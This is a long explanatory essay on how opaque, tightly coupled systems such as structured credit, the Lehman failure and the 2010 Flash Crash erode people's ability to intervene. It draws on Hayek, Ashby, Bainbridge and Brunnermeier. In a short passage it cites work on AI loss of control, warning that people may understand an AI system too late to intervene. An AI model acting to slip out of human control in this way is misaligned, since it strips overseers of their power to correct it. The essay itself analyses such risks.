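# How markets and geopolitics can become too complex for people to understand, and what that does to their power to intervene

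## What it takes to understand a system well enough to intervene

Financial markets, supply chains, military alliances and the networks that warn governments of a nuclear attack are complex systems. Each has many parts that "interact in a non-simple way", a phrase that *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes from the economist Herbert Simon. Someone may know every part of such a system and still struggle to predict what the whole will do.

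People built markets and geopolitical systems piece by piece, usually for good reasons, and they keep linking them to one another and handing parts of them to computer programs. These systems can become opaque, meaning that the people responsible for them cannot explain or predict their behaviour well enough to act on it. Intervention, a deliberate act to stop, slow or redirect a system that is going wrong, may then become guesswork, come too late, or do more damage than the original fault.

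The worry that markets and geopolitics can become too complex to understand is easy to overstate. No one has ever known every trade in a market or every thought in a rival government's cabinet, and markets and diplomacy have mostly carried on. People need to know enough to act well, and how much that is depends on what "understand" means.

### Understanding relative to a question

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, ties understanding to a question. The question fixes three things: the quantity *a* that someone wants to know, the set of interventions under which the answer has to stay right, and a tolerance ε, the largest error that does not matter. Call a person's picture of the system M. It amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement M′ (a picture that adds true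 detail) and every intervention *i* in the set,

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε.

In words, more detail would not change the answer by enough to matter, even after someone intervenes.

Suppose a town's records show that 10,000 cars cross its toll bridge each day, and the town can accept an error of 500. The records are enough to predict tomorrow's traffic at the present toll. If the town doubles the toll, a prediction based on the records is still 10,000, but a more detailed model that includes the free bridge upstream predicts 6,000. The difference is eight times the error the town can accept, so the town understands its bridge well enough to staff the booths but not to set the toll. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, which says that a relationship that held under one policy shifts when the policy changes, because people adjust to the change.

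The statement "nobody understands the economy" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the question. Brunnermeier notes that a refinement that overturns the answer can refute a claim to understand, but nothing can certify one. So the people in charge of a system cannot establish beforehand that they understand it, only that no refinement so far has overturned their answer.

His own example is aspirin. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. The pharmacologist John Vane didn't supply a deeper model of how it works until 1971. Here M is the doctor's rule of thumb (this dose relieves this pain), *i* is giving the drug, and M′ is the same rule plus Vane's biochemistry. The right prescription is the same under both, so society understood aspirin, for the purpose of prescribing it, some seventy years before anyone knew the mechanism.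 The rule would not have helped anyone find other uses for the drug.

Such coarse knowledge was safe because people had reason to trust the scientific institutions that checked the drug, and because aspirin does not adapt to the person who prescribes it. But traders and governments watch what the authorities do and change their behaviour in response, so a rule about them that held for years can fail when someone relies on it.

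Most people who take aspirin have checked none of this themselves. They rely on a pharmacist, who relies on a regulator, who relies on trials. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding, in which a group understands something that no member understands alone. Each member holds part of the knowledge, and the parts together pass the test when they are joined by institutions that every member can justifiably trust. In his account, trust is justified when at least one member understands each part and the institutions can judge performance, detect deviations and impose consequences.

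It can also lose that understanding in two quite different ways. A part may go missing, because the last person who held it has retired or because nobody ever held it. Or every part may still be in somebody's head while the checks that justified relying on one another have stopped working. In that case no individual has become more ignorant, and the group has. (Brunnermeier's main concern is a further relation, asymmetric understanding, in which one party can predict the other's responses while the other systematically misreads it.)

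### Hayek's objection

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives a reason not to be troubled by much of this. On his account, the economy has always run without any single person understanding it. He argued that the facts it depends on never exist in one place. A shipper knows which tramp steamers will sail half empty, for example, and a manager knows of an idle machine. Much of this knowledge cannot enter statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

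Prices let people adjust to changes without knowing what caused them. Suppose that a new use for tin turns up, or a source of tin disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so its users buy less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. As the adjustment spreads through the whole economy, tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek thought it "very significant that it does not matter" which of the two causes made tin scarce. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who said that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

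In Brunnermeier's terms, though, the tin user does understand, because his question is how much tin to use at today's price, and no further detail about mines or new inventions would change the answer. So Hayek's argument shows that some questions require little understanding, not that understanding is unnecessary.

An authority that intervenes has to understand more than the buyer does. Imagine a government that holds a stockpile of tin and sees the price climbing. If the cause is a flooded mine that will reopen in a month, selling from the stockpile will supply users until then. If the cause is a new industry that has permanently raised demand, the same sale will use up the stockpile and delay an adjustment that users must make anyway. The buyer could ignore the cause, but it determines whether the intervention works. Because the government is trying to change the system's behaviour rather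 than taking it as given, it has to know what would happen under conditions that have not yet occurred.

This is often a good argument for leaving the tin market alone, as a follower of Hayek might reply. But it assumes that prices still carry good information, and Brunnermeier points out that they do so only if people know roughly how other people's knowledge got into them. In a fire sale, forced selling lowers prices, which forces others to sell. The price of an asset falls because its holders need cash, so a buyer who reads the fall as news about what the asset is worth draws the wrong conclusion. Some systems also have no prices. An officer who sees a missile warning has no market to consult, and he cannot leave the matter alone, because doing nothing is also a decision.

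A system's complexity is mainly a problem for the people who sometimes have to intervene in it, because they may need to understand the whole system to do so. Ordinary participants lose little by not understanding it, so the justified worry is narrower than the popular one.

### Complexity, coupling and the supply of responses

The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed to two features of a system that might leave such people without knowledge just when they need it. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. When it breaks, the valley floods at once, and everybody knows why. A large university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can last for months before another department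 notices. When a system has both features, people do not know what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow expected such systems to have serious accidents however careful their operators were, and writers on nuclear history still disagree about whether he was right.

A system that depends on many components can be fragile even when people know what all of them are. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives the simplest case, in which a system needs all N of its components and component *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The whole system then fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). If there are fifty components and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Anyone with the list of components can calculate this. But in a system with interactive complexity, nobody has the full list, and the failures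 are not independent. For example, Kolt and colleagues mention power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts.

Manheim thinks the dependence is growing. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when one of these failed. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, and if the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed he has or what he usually orders. Manheim supports his claim with examples rather than measurements, and he acknowledges a counterexample in computer networks, which engineers designed to keep running even though individual computers fail all the time. He replies that such designs protect against the faults their builders expected.

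Knowing what is wrong also helps little without enough different ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. His camera needs at least twenty settings if every negative is to be equally sharp and exposed to the same degree.

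If the photographer has twenty subjects but only five camera settings, and different subjects give different results at any one setting, then each setting can produce a given result, such as a perfect negative, for at most one subject. Five settings can produce that result for at most five subjects, so twenty subjects leave him with at least 20 ÷ 5 = 4 different results, whichever settings he chooses. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby concluded that however total Hitler's control over Germany was said to be, his power to regulate it was limited to one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. This conclusion is close to Hayek's point about the central planner, but Ashby reached it by counting.

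A later theorem does link regulation to understanding. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, showed that under broad conditions any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must model the system it regulates, in the sense of being isomorphic with it, or having a structure that mirrors the system's own.

Real authorities are rarely the best possible regulator, and critics have found Ashby's law less general than it sounds. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways of controlling a system. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, describes a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet copes with a complicated environment. It also notes that buffering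 can reduce variety without any matching response. A bank's capital is such a buffer, since it absorbs a loss whatever the cause. These objections matter because they leave room for measures that work without a diagnosis.

### What automation does to the people in reserve

Many complex systems run automatically most of the time, with people on hand for emergencies. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied this arrangement in process plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

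An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system is badly placed to do so. Manual skill decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle the process like a beginner. Operators develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know the plant's present state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do this.

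Watching an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. And if engineers installed a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore look safe for twenty years and become less safe when those operators retired. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She thought better design and regular practice could ease the problem, and her recommendations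 included having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

### Three conditions and five questions

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. To intervene in a system that is going wrong, people therefore need to recognise the problem, have enough time to act, and have a means of intervening whose consequences they can bear.

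People can fail to recognize what state a system is in even while watching it. Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller may hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault has grown beyond control. A person may also know that something is wrong without knowing the system's state, like Ashby's railway signalman, who can see that there is fog but not where the trains are.

Waiting to understand a system better reduces the benefit of intervening, sometimes to nothing. Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time people properly understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare the choice to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good early, when there is the least evidence to go on.

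People most often forget that intervening requires a lever, a usable means of acting on the system. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically, without a diagnosis. That is impossible with an aircraft in the air, and markets have the same difficulty. In Brunnermeier's view, a kill switch, which shuts an automated system off at once, would stop trading programs with their hedges half finished and set off margin calls. These are demands for more cash or collateral from investors whose positions, held with borrowed money, have lost value. A kill switch would be much easier to use if a working system run by people could take over.

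Understanding is not on this list, and that is deliberate. It helps with every item: people who understand a system spot trouble sooner, lose less time, and can reach for something milder than the off switch. But where the alarm is loud, the failure slow and the stop cheap, people can do well while understanding very little. How much understanding an intervention needs is something to find out case by case, and for any given crisis five questions bring it out:

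1. What did the people in charge not know?
2. How long did they have?
3. What lever did they pull?
4. Did the lever need understanding in order to work?
5. How long did it take anyone to explain what had happened?

A further matter is what people learned afterwards and whether the knowledge lasted, because the most alarming version of the worry depends on it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

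That version usually combines three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of the same problem in arguments about AI catastrophe.

The most modest claim, which Hayek would have readily accepted, is that people do not understand these systems. By Brunnermeier's definition, one badly wrong answer to a stated question about a stated intervention is enough to show that people do not understand the system with respect to that question. Such answers are easy to find.

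The claim that people understand these systems less than they used to is a stronger one. Testing it requires comparing how well people understood the same question at two dates, which is hard because the systems change and the interesting questions change with them. The records are also uneven, because the inquiries that document how little everyone understood follow crises, not quiet decades. If Hayek is right, people's understanding was limited to begin with. Bainbridge describes how operators could come to know less than their predecessors, but her evidence comes from control rooms, and whether it applies to finance ministries is an open question.

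The strongest claim is that people who no longer understand a system hand more of it to automatic control, which gives them less practice, so they understand it even less and hand over more. Bainbridge explains how automation leads to lost skill. Brunnermeier expects human trading expertise to decline in a similar way as markets depend more on AI, unless regulators keep a separate venue for it. Neither shows the whole cycle happening. To establish it, someone would have to show that lost understanding leads to further delegation, and that what people learn from each failure does not make up for what they forget between failures. A crisis whose lessons people wrote down, acted on and still remembered when the next one came would count against the claim. Manheim similarly concedes that his own hypothesis assumes fragility stays hard to identify, and would fail if people got good at finding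 it.

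## Structured credit and the failure of Lehman Brothers, 2007–2009

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans and ended with governments supporting much of the world's banking system. Investors had wrongly believed that some bonds were almost riskless. Then, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the authorities could not tell which other firms might fail too. These were separate failures of understanding, since a regulator who understood every bond could still have failed to understand how the firms that held them were connected.

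### From home loans to CDOs of CDOs

A bank that makes a home loan can collect the payments for thirty years or sell the loan. Before the crisis, lenders sold many loans to companies that existed only to hold them. These companies paid for the loans by selling bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, and passed the homeowners' payments on to the bondholders. A typical pool contained some 5,000 loans, according to *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's director for financial stability.

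The company sold ranked claims called tranches. The junior tranche took the first losses, the mezzanine tranche took the next, and the senior tranche lost nothing until the others were worthless. If the bondholders had shared all losses equally, each bond would have been as risky as the average loan.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default, while the junior claim fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of failing and the junior claim a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance. But if the two bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single bond.

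The bank can then combine the junior claims from two such pools into a new pool and again sell a senior and a junior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both of the original junior claims fail. If defaults are independent, the probability of this is 0.19² = 3.6%, so the new senior claim is safer than the original bonds, even though it is made from the riskiest part of each pool.

A pool of bonds or loans cut up in this way is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Many CDOs held tranches of mortgage-backed securities, and a CDO of CDOs, or CDO², held tranches of other CDOs. The share of CDOs that held such tranches rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006, by value. Rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid, gave their top grade, AAA, to about 60% of structured products and less than 1% of company bonds.

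### How a small error ruins a safe tranche

Coval and colleagues simulated forty pools of 100 bonds to test how far those grades could be trusted. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, in which case its holder would recover half its value. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine tranche those from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche the rest. Each default cost the pool 0.5%, so the mezzanine tranche was safe through twelve defaults and worthless after twenty-four. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and were independent across pools.

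They then combined the forty mezzanine tranches into a CDO², cut it at the same percentages, and graded everything by historical default rates. This is how the grades changed when they altered one assumption at a time (plus and minus signs left out):

| Assumption | CDO, senior | CDO, mezzanine | CDO², mezzanine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default rate 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
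| Default rate 10% | A | CCC | below the scale |
| Correlation 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB | B | C |

An error of two and a half percentage points in the default rate would have moved the underlying bonds only slightly within the BB range, but it lowered the mezzanine tranche of the CDO² from AAA to BBB. At a default rate of 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff.

This happens because the tranche is thin. When the default rate is 10%, an ordinary mezzanine tranche loses about 8% of its value on average, which is bearable. A claim on forty of those tranches starts losing money when their combined losses reach 6% of their total value, and is wiped out at 12%. The average loss has therefore moved from well below that range to near the middle of it.

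Securities lost much less when the pool had been sliced only once. The senior tranche of the original CDO lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff when the default rate doubled, although its rating fell. The simulation also understated the CDO²'s risk in one respect by treating the mortgage pools as independent. Real pools were not, because they drew on the same regions and years of lending.

In Brunnermeier's terms, a buyer of AAA bonds asks whether the bonds will pay and can tolerate almost no error in the answer. Historically, only 0.19% of bonds with that grade had defaulted within ten years. The CDO² therefore magnified errors in a market where even small ones mattered. Large-scale subprime lending (lending to borrowers with poor credit records) was also recent, so people had had little time to measure the default rates.

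Eighteen months before Lehman failed, the rating agency Fitch could already identify the change in its house-price assumption that would overturn its ratings, and it disclosed this when asked. On a conference call in March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked what Fitch's model assumed about house prices. Fitch said the model assumed they would rise by a low or middling single-digit percentage a year. If prices stayed flat for long, the model would begin to break down, and if they fell by 1% or 2% a year it would break down completely, with damage that might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

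After house prices fell, rating agencies cut twenty-seven of the thirty AAA tranches of mortgage-related CDOs that Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007 to "junk", the grades below BBB. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from 98.35 to about 5 by August 2008.

Complexity explains only part of this. In 2006 a manager at one rating agency called the CDO market a monster in an email and hoped that he and his colleagues would be rich and retired before it collapsed. Moody's earned 44% of its revenue that year from rating structured products, and international rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. The email suggests that some people in the industry understood the danger and carried on anyway. But Coval and colleagues argue that regulators and investors, like the agencies, failed to see how tranches magnify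 small errors, and the investors, at least, had little reason to pretend not to understand.

### Reading the documents

By Haldane's count, a careful buyer tracing a CDO² back to the original loans would have started with a prospectus of about 300 pages. The CDO² held around 125 CDO tranches, each with its own 300-page prospectus, and each of those was backed by around 150 mortgage-backed securities with 200-page prospectuses.

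Haldane concluded that the buyer would have to read more than a billion pages, and the figure became famous. It is wrong, because his formula multiplies pages by pages. On his own inputs the answer is

300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200) = 3,787,800 pages.

At two minutes a page and 2,000 working hours a year, reading it all would take about sixty-three years. Overlaps between the pools would shorten that, and nobody needs to read every page to judge a bond. But investors did not read even the part they feasibly could have, and a buyer who trusted the AAA grade had no obvious reason to.

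### Hiding bad assets in full view

Economists had long thought that a buyer with unlimited patience and a correct model of default was safe. The seller of a pool of loans knows more about them than the buyer does, just as the seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but tranching can fix this. A seller who keeps the junior tranche, which takes the first losses, shows that he trusts the loans. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved a version of this result for a seller with a single pool.

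In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge (2011) showed that it can fail when a bank sells many CDOs at once. In a smaller version of their model, a bank has 10,000 assets, including 500 lemons that will certainly default. Each of the others defaults with a probability of one half. The bank sorts the assets into 100 pools of 100 and sells a claim on each pool that pays a fixed sum if at most 65 of the pool's assets default, and nothing otherwise.

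If the bank spreads the lemons evenly, each pool holds five and averages 52 or 53 defaults. The chance that a pool has more than 65, which would make the claim on it fail, is about 0.4%, so probably none of the 100 claims fails. If the bank instead puts 30 lemons into each of 16 pools, those pools average 65 defaults, and a claim on one of them fails almost half the time. On average, about seven claims then fail instead of fewer than one, although the bank owns the same assets in both cases.

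The buyer can see which kinds of asset are in each pool but doesn't know which kinds are lemons. His only clue is that some group of pools shares suspiciously many of the same kinds. He could check every group, but there are more than a billion billion ways to choose sixteen pools from a hundred. A clever search might well succeed in an example this small. For large portfolios, the argument relies on a conjecture that no efficient method exists for finding an unusually dense cluster of links planted in a random network (the "planted dense subgraph" problem). Cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme based on the same conjecture.

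Under that assumption, the hidden loss can exceed the total value of the bad assets, because a few extra defaults cancel a whole payment. Publishing every transaction would not help. In some versions of the model, the buyer cannot prove the tampering even after losing money.

The theorem shows that such rigging is possible, but nobody has shown that banks did it. According to the paper, the model would be hard to test against historical data because the tampering is hard to detect. The conjecture about dense clusters is also a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly). In the best-known allegation of rigging, the American securities regulator accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against a CDO help choose its mortgages. That required no cryptography, because the buyers did not know about the arrangement.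 The paper also offers a partial remedy by showing that, in its simple setting, derivatives can be designed so that a seller cannot tamper with them.

### What the authorities knew in September 2008

Many firms that held CDOs had also traded credit default swaps, contracts in which one party pays another if a borrower defaults. A bank that buys this protection needs to know whether the seller, its counterparty, can pay. That depends on whether the seller's own counterparties can pay, and so on. If every firm has 200 counterparties, there may be 40,000 relationships two steps away.

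Haldane described simulations in which Bank of England staff tested how this affects prices. When firms were unlikely to fail and people knew roughly how they were linked, increasing the number of counterparties from two to fifty spread risk and narrowed the range of defensible prices for a swap from ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to zero. When firms had a 30% chance of failing and the links were obscure, the same increase widened the range from 63 basis points to 136.

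Lehman was believed to be a party to about $5 trillion of these contracts. Regulators mostly collected data on individual banks, and had little on the links between them or on the vehicles banks kept off their balance sheets. Haldane compared this to judging an electricity grid from data on its power stations but not its power lines. He thought investigators who had started with one firm and followed its contracts outwards might have found the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on a great many CDOs, before the crisis exposed it.

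Officials met the heads of the big banks in New York on Friday 12 September 2008 and had the weekend to find a buyer for Lehman. They couldn't arrange a sale, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday. The following week Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that officials had judged that investors had had time to protect themselves. This prediction about what would happen without a rescue was badly wrong.

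Accounts differ on whether ignorance explains the decision not to rescue Lehman. Bernanke and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, later said that the Federal Reserve could not legally lend to Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball examined the record and concluded that Lehman had enough and that political pressure strongly influenced the decision. If Ball is right, better data on the links between financial firms might have strengthened the case for a rescue without being enough to secure one.

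On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Officials acted because they knew that large banks depended on AIG's promises, but they did not know how much money AIG would need. Within two months the government had to enlarge and restructure the rescue.

That same Tuesday, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that had bought Lehman's debt, announced that its $1 shares were worth 97 cents. Money-market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them much like bank accounts. After the announcement, investors pulled money out of other funds too, including funds that held no Lehman debt. The run threatened ordinary businesses because these funds bought much of the short-term debt that companies issued to pay their bills.

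Meanwhile banks hoarded cash, and their fire sales of assets weakened other banks. Haldane notes that net payouts on Lehman's swaps came to only about $5 billion. That isn't directly comparable with the $5 trillion, which is a gross figure, but firms that expected losses on the larger scale had good reason to freeze. The direct losses did much less damage than the uncertainty about which firms would bear them.

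A full account of Lehman's failure took much longer than the weekend officials had to try to prevent it. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner published a report of more than 2,000 pages in March 2010. The official commission on the crisis reported in January 2011, and four of its ten members dissented from its explanation.

### Guarantees and stress tests

On 19 September 2008 the Treasury offered to guarantee the shares that investors already held in money-market funds. Officials did not need to know which assets each fund held, because investors with a government guarantee had no reason to withdraw their money, whatever the fund owned. Withdrawals slowed, and the program ended a year later without paying any claims.

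A government can guarantee debts and stop a run without understanding much, but it may need to understand a great deal to know what the guarantee will cost. At the end of the same month, Ireland's government guaranteed almost all the debts of its main banks, believing they were short of cash but fundamentally sound. The American guarantee covered mostly good assets, but the Irish banks' assets were bad, and their losses helped push the state into an international rescue in 2010.

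By early 2009 American banks had received public money, but investors still could not tell which of them were solvent. Examiners put the nineteen largest through the same test, estimating what each would lose over two years in a deep recession, and in May the authorities published the results for each bank. Ten banks had to raise about $75 billion in total. The Treasury was ready to supply whatever they could not raise elsewhere, but most got the money from private investors.

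The stress test took months and a lot of expertise, but unlike a guarantee, it gave people a reason to treat one bank differently from another. It depended on the Treasury's offer, because a bad result might otherwise have started a run. Investors also learn from a published test only if they believe the people who ran it. European supervisors published their own stress test in July 2010 and found only a tiny shortage of capital, but Ireland's banks needed rescuing again within months.

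### When ignorance is useful

The economists Gary Gorton, Tri Vi Dang and Bengt Holmström argue that debt markets work because lenders don't need to know exactly what the collateral is worth. They would therefore disagree that opacity was a fault from the start. Suppose someone lends $80 against a building worth either $100 or $150. The loan is safe in both cases, so nobody can profit from finding out which it is, and everybody can trade the loan quickly at face value. If the building may now be worth only $60, people can profit from finding out, and those who don't know its value stop trading with anyone who might.

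On this view, a crisis begins when people have reason to examine debt that they previously had no need to examine before trading. More disclosure beforehand could make things worse by encouraging them to examine it. Gorton points to nineteenth-century American banking panics, when the banks' clearing houses stopped publishing figures on individual members and issued certificates that all the members backed jointly.

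This argument can be reconciled with the lesson of the 2009 stress test, because in both cases an institution with access to the books stood behind the banks. Depositors could remain ignorant of what the banks held because that institution had examined it. The trouble in 2007 was that the institutions everyone relied on, chiefly the rating agencies, had not looked closely enough either. The opacity that makes debt easy to trade also lets sellers hide bad assets. Under this argument, then, ordinary holders of debt don't need to examine what backs it, but the agencies and authorities that vouch for it do.

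### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argued that regulators had tried to understand too much. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays constant. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long. Its successors were 347 and 616 pages, and by 2012 a large bank might have to estimate several million parameters, often from a few years of data.

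They tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of them later failed or needed government intervention. The official capital ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk, did not distinguish these banks from the survivors. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets, did distinguish them, and was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the start for the banks that failed.

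The result reversed among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk may be easier to measure in small, ordinary banks, or that American banks, which already faced a limit on leverage, may have responded to it by choosing riskier assets.

If the latter is right, the Lucas critique applies to the simple rule too, because large banks could respond in the same way once regulators relied on it, which could make the rule less effective.

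Another test supports simplicity without raising this problem. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators of bank health to random samples of the small banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity, the share of assets held in cash, bank deposits and government bonds. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found the case persuasive.

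The later international rules kept risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio. This is a reasonable hedge, since each measure is weak where the other is strong. And because capital is a buffer, a rule that requires more of it can work even when the regulator's diagnosis is wrong. (Brunnermeier has since argued for blunt rules of a similar kind in markets with AI traders.)

### What became visible afterwards

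Governments acted on the lesson about networks. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries, meeting in Pittsburgh, agreed that standard derivatives should pass through central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller. Each firm then has to worry about one hub instead of a long chain of firms it doesn't know. According to the magazine Nautilus, Janet Yellen, then at the Federal Reserve, contrasted the tangle of swap contracts with the hub-and-spoke network that regulators wanted. Haldane had supported the change but warned that it would work only if the hub could not fail.

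The G20 also wanted firms to report their derivatives to central databases. European rules in force since 2024 provide for up to 203 items of information on a contract. Authorities can therefore see much more than they could in 2008, but more data does not necessarily give them an overall view. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, banks lost more than $10 billion on swaps tied to a handful of shares. Each bank had seen only its own contracts with Archegos, not the total. American dealers did not have to start reporting swaps of that kind until November 2021.

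Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how the authorities could close them without a panic. In 2024 American regulators criticised how four of the eight largest banks planned to unwind their derivatives, which had been among the hardest parts of Lehman's bankruptcy. They told the banks to fix this in the plans due in July 2025.

The plans have had one hard test. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Switzerland had a plan ready for it, but the government instead used emergency law to arrange a takeover by a rival bank, UBS, over a weekend. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. Swiss officials had far more information than American officials had in 2008, but they still did not trust their prediction of what a planned failure would do.

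People still remember structured credit too. In October 2025 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that slicing and tranching of loans had reappeared in private credit, where investment funds lend instead of banks, and that this alarmed anyone who had been involved before the crisis. Bailey was a senior official at the Bank in 2008. Officials with that experience are now reaching retirement, like the manual operators on whom Bainbridge's automated plants depended.

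## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the Treasury flash rally of 2014

American officials had a weekend to try to save Lehman Brothers. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour, before any official could find out why. In October 2014 the yield on American government debt plunged and rebounded in twelve minutes. Computer programs did much of the trading in both markets. Many of the programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell thousands of times a day, hold each position briefly and end the day with almost none.

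### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall, and news about the whole market usually affects the E-mini's price first. Other traders then buy whichever is cheaper, E-minis or shares, and sell the other, which moves share prices too.

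Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled markets that day. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), starts its account at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

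Under this rule, the program can swamp the market even while supplying a small share of the trading, because volume includes purchases by traders who don't want to keep what they buy. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although no new investor has arrived. Something like this happened at 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, about half of all the trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

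By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the sale of 1,100 contracts in the last half-second of the fall pushed the price down 12.75 index points. The final six points took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next, so stop orders can produce a fire sale without anyone making a decision.

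At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by this point and sold the other 40,000 as the price rose.

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms had paused their trading programs because such large price moves might have meant that their data were faulty. For some shares, the only quotes left were stub quotes, absurd prices such as a penny or $100,000 that market makers posted because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent.

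Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at a 55% loss could not undo the sale. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

### The candidates for a cause

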